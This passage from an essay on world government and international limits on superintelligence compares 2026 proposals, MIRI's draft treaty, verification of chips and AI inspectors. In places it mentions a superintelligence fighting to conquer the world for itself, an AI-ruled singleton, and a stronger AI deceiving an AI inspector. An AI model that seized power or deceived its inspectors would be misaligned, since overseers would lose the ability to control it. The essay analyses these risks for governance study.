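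Somin thinks a world state would remove one of the best protections against bad government, because people could no longer move to a better one and no free society would exist elsewhere as an example. Rebels would also have no foreign support like the French army and fleet that helped the American colonists win at Yorktown in 1781.

However, emigration can also protect a regime by getting rid of its opponents. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave for Florida in a few months. In a world state, opponents would have nowhere to go, and some of them would resist. A world government with poor surveillance might therefore face more unrest than today's dictatorships do, though excellent surveillance might prevent most of the added unrest.

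The most serious threats would probably come from people inside the government. A coup today needs many officers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI commanded the armed forces, a coup would need only the few people able to change the AI's orders. A coalition could also split over votes. MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's share of the votes, so that no member can gain power by rapidly increasing its population, for example with digital people. They recognise that the shares could become very disproportionate over time, and a member with most of the population but few of the votes would have a strong reason to leave.

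Such a member could leave for space. Messages between Earth and the nearest star take more than four years each way, so a colony there would be less closely supervised than India was in the age of sail. A world state could send copies of its AI to govern the colony, but it would then depend on those copies staying loyal for centuries.

The founders could prevent most coups and splits by building an AI that refuses all new orders, but then they could no longer correct mistakes or rule through it. If they kept the power to change its goals, anyone who captured that power could change them too. The most durable arrangement may therefore be a singleton ruled only by the AI.

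## The international limits on AI proposed in 2026

Governments that fear a rival's AI project could agree to limit every AI project instead of sabotaging the rival's. They would give a common authority the power to enforce the limits, but each country would keep its own army, taxes and laws. The Baruch Plan proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. In 2026 researchers, company executives and the UN Secretary-General all proposed international rules for AI, though most said little about enforcement.

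### When a single-purpose authority would be a singleton

An authority that governed only AI could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if nobody could successfully challenge it. Suppose an agency could find and stop every attempt to build superintelligence, even by the United States or China. If only superintelligence could overturn the existing order, the agency would control whether that order could be overturned.

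But the agency would also have to survive an ordinary attack, because it would not be supreme if American troops could quickly shut it down. It would need better weapons or better AI than any of its members, and then only its own rules or design would limit it to a single purpose.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is an example of ordinary cooperation between states. It has 193 member states, and by July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. The organisation could investigate, but it had no forces of its own, so each member decided for itself how to respond, and in 2017 the United States bombed a Syrian airbase.

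An agreement between the United States and China to police AI everywhere is harder to classify. Countries such as Brazil or Nigeria could hardly resist the two together, so they might live much as they would under a singleton. But two separate governments would still be in charge, and they could come into conflict. The agreement would create a singleton only if neither could leave, for example because both had handed control of their chips to a jointly designed AI, as *AI 2027* describes.

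### Six proposals

In January 2026 Forethought proposed an international project to build AGI and a global convention on the intelligence explosion. Three more proposals followed that November: France's Paris Call, a request by UN Secretary-General António Guterres for a global framework, and a plan for shared limits from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI. The most detailed text is a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit.

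| Proposal | Who decides | What it limits | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AGI project | Governments in an American-led coalition | AGI work outside the project, if members ban it | Member governments | Members could withhold chips |
| Global convention | Governments that attend | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI companies and "society" | How far AI may exceed people | Not stated | Not stated |
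| Guterres's framework | UN member states | No fixed limit, but shared safety measures | Independent evaluators | Not stated |
| Paris Call | National authorities | No fixed limit, but shared standards | National authorities and outside evaluators | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Size of training runs, and some research | Inspectors who track chips | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force |

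Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for building AGI jointly and describes the best version of such a project. Forethought explains that following one model, Intelsat, would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes but needed the support of members with another 12.5% for major decisions, so it kept most of the control while its partners had some influence. A similar AGI project would limit AI only if its members also stopped their own companies from building AGI outside it.

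Forethought published William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* on the same day. It proposes that governments commit in advance to meet once an explosion begins, and to pause the most advanced work while they negotiate. Governments may find it easier to agree on this now, when nobody can be sure who will be ahead. But a government that is ahead when the explosion starts will have a strong reason not to attend.

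Altman and Brockman want the limits to rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they have not said where to set it.

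They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = 1/(p₁·p₂·…·p_N)^(1/N)

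A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8 scores 8, and one that always gives it 1 in 4 gets a better score of 4. The measure is inexpensive and precise, but it would work poorly against a company that wanted to cheat. The company could submit a weaker model for testing, or improve a model's skills by trial and error after it had learned to predict text. An inspector would need to know that the tested model was the company's best.

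Altman and Brockman were more specific about enforcement in 2023, when they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable AI projects and restrict their use. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to much weaker systems. The 2026 plan keeps this threshold but doesn't name an inspector.

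Some companies have slowed down on their own. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres had warned in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify will not solve the problem. A rival can't tell from outside whether a company's data centres are idle or being used for something else.

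Guterres proposed a global AI safety framework of his own on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, before that deadline.

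At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a smaller demand that might be easier to meet. She wants every buyer of an AI service to be able to cut it off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. That would give a small state some control without any world authority, though only over the AI it buys.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The companies promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training, but accepted outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris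 Call* (2026).

Two weeks later, President Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. This would penalize companies that reject the Paris Call, and few AI companies could afford to lose the European market. But it would have little effect on a military project that sells nothing.

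### What the draft treaty would allow

MIRI's draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit between what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a place that inspectors can monitor. People could keep using existing models.

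We can check how these numbers fit together. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run takes

time in seconds = operations/(number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

With 16 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about five years, so a group too small to need monitoring could not easily break the ban. The same run would take about nine hours at Huawei's Horinger site and about 40 minutes at SpaceX's Colossus 2. The treaty therefore depends on inspectors knowing at all times what the large sites are being used for.

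It also depends on penalties. Suppose a government would gain G by secretly building superintelligence and would suffer P if others caught it in time to stop it. If d is the chance of being caught, the threat deters the government only if

d > G/(G + P)

If the penalty P is 20, deterring a minor violation worth 5 requires a detection rate above 20%, but deterring one worth 100 requires a rate above 83%. Sanctions may stop a company from training a slightly larger chatbot, but they would probably not stop a government that expected to dominate the world. The draft therefore allows members to sabotage or attack a site as a last resort. Doing this to a nuclear power would be as dangerous as punishing the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch Plan.

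Scher and colleagues think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist.

### A treaty against war

An earlier proposal would limit the reasons for using superintelligence as a weapon. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk of war from a militarised artificial superintelligence* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper worry that a state could use superintelligence to conquer the world, or that a superintelligence could fight to conquer it for itself. They think both are more likely in a world that still treats war as normal. They want all states to sign a treaty that ends existing wars and rules out new ones, together with a convention on cyberweapons and AI.

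The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, but it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Carayannis and Draper rely on the idea that states often join treaties out of both self-interest and concern for their reputation, and then partly adapt to the rules. They hope that a superintelligence might value peace for similar reasons. That hope seems weak, because a machine that nobody can threaten has much less reason than a state to care about its reputation, unless its developers made it care.

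The treaty would not create a singleton, because states would keep their weapons and could still break it. It might still help a narrower agreement on AI, because a government that trusts its neighbours not to attack has less need to race them to develop AI.

### The United States and China

No limit on superintelligence can work without the United States and China, and their public positions are far apart. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that President Trump had played down the risk from AI a week earlier.

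The two governments have been more willing to talk in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held their first AI dialogue around the time of the Council meeting. When President Xi visited Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). China's account of the talks mentions jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

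The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since announced the dialogue's launch, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its own AI.

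Each country's position fits its interests. A cap on computing power would take away much of the American lead in hardware. China would lose less and might gain time to catch up. In 1946 the country that was ahead offered controls and the one behind refused them. Today the roles are partly reversed, although China has not said whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The incident channel could lead to further agreements. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and, within weeks, on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. They agreed to limit missiles only in 1972, when both could count launch sites by satellite. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief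 executive, Dario Amodei, suggested at the Security Council starting with narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to evaluate and verify AI.

### Is AI easier to police than uranium?

A large AI project is harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year might use only 60 kilowatts, about as much as fifty American homes, and Iran built one inside a mountain. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts, 2,500 times as much, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Chips are also easier to track than uranium. Uranium deposits exist in dozens of countries, but inspectors at the chipmaker TSMC and its supplier ASML could count nearly every new advanced AI chip.

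The advantage disappears once a model is trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and a thief with a fast connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. Uranium cannot be copied, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh it. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb.

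Training an AI model to a given performance also takes less computing power over time, whereas a uranium bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did in 1945, apart from improvements in design. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 3 × 10²¹, and 16 H100s could do it in less than a week. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as computing power. But ideas are even harder to inspect than chips, since a researcher can work one out on paper.

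An international agreement could probably control frontier AI for some years, while training it still requires huge data centres, but the rules would gradually stop working. That time might be enough to make AI safer or to negotiate a better agreement, but it could run out very quickly if AI itself started to find training methods that needed less computing power.

### How inspectors could use AI

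The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, so counting them is not enough. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced the same problem with nuclear plants. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the owner's records.

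A small sample can be enough. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a site's chips and an inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 95% for 300 chips. Checking them is no help if the owner keeps a second, undeclared site. In a world with 20 million H100s, losing track of 1% would leave 200,000, more than twice the capacity of Horinger.

AI could search satellite pictures, electricity records and shipping documents for such a site. It could also make inspections less intrusive. A human inspector who reads a company's training code may remember its secrets, but an AI inspector could read everything, report only whether the project had broken the rules, and then be deleted. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and a project with better AI might deceive it.

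A trusted AI could help negotiators in a similar way. Each government could privately tell it the worst terms it would accept, and the AI would announce whether any deal satisfied both. But each government has a reason to exaggerate. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in a simple sale where neither the buyer nor the seller knows what the goods are worth to the other, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. An AI that could inspect each side's real position would avoid part of this problem because it would not have to take their word, but few governments would let it see their war plans.

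### Would a narrow authority grow into a world state?

The EU is the best example of an authority that grew. In 1952 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which later developed into the EU. The political scientist Ernst Haas, who called this process spillover, argued that once countries manage one industry together, problems in related industries push them to manage those together too. But the founders wanted this to happen. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the coal and steel plan in 1950, described it as a first step towards a European federation.

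Most international authorities have not grown in this way. The International Telecommunication Union was founded in 1865 and the Universal Postal Union in 1874, and neither collects taxes or commands troops.

An AI authority would be under more pressure to expand. As training became cheaper, it would have to supervise smaller and smaller groups of computers, and eventually perhaps laptops and researchers' conversations. If AI did most of the world's work, deciding how much AI each country could run would also mean deciding how fast its economy grew and how strong its army was. Members would disagree over those decisions, and the authority would need some way to settle the disputes.

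But a working authority would remove much of the reason for wanting a world state. People who now want one because of AI mostly fear that a single project will dominate everyone, or that humanity will lose control of the technology. If an agreement prevented both, governments could keep their armies and independence. This resembles Deudney's approach to nuclear weapons, in which states restrain each other without a common ruler.

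The two views can both be right, because an authority could supervise every computer on Earth and still leave the use of force to its members. Such an authority would be a very intrusive inspector, but not a state by Weber's definition. The need to act quickly might change that, because members of the Security Council can argue for weeks about an inspector's report, while a large data centre might finish a dangerous, prohibited run in days. If members let the authority cut off the power or attack the site without asking them first, they would be giving it the final say over one use of force. Wendt's world state would need the final say over all uses of force.
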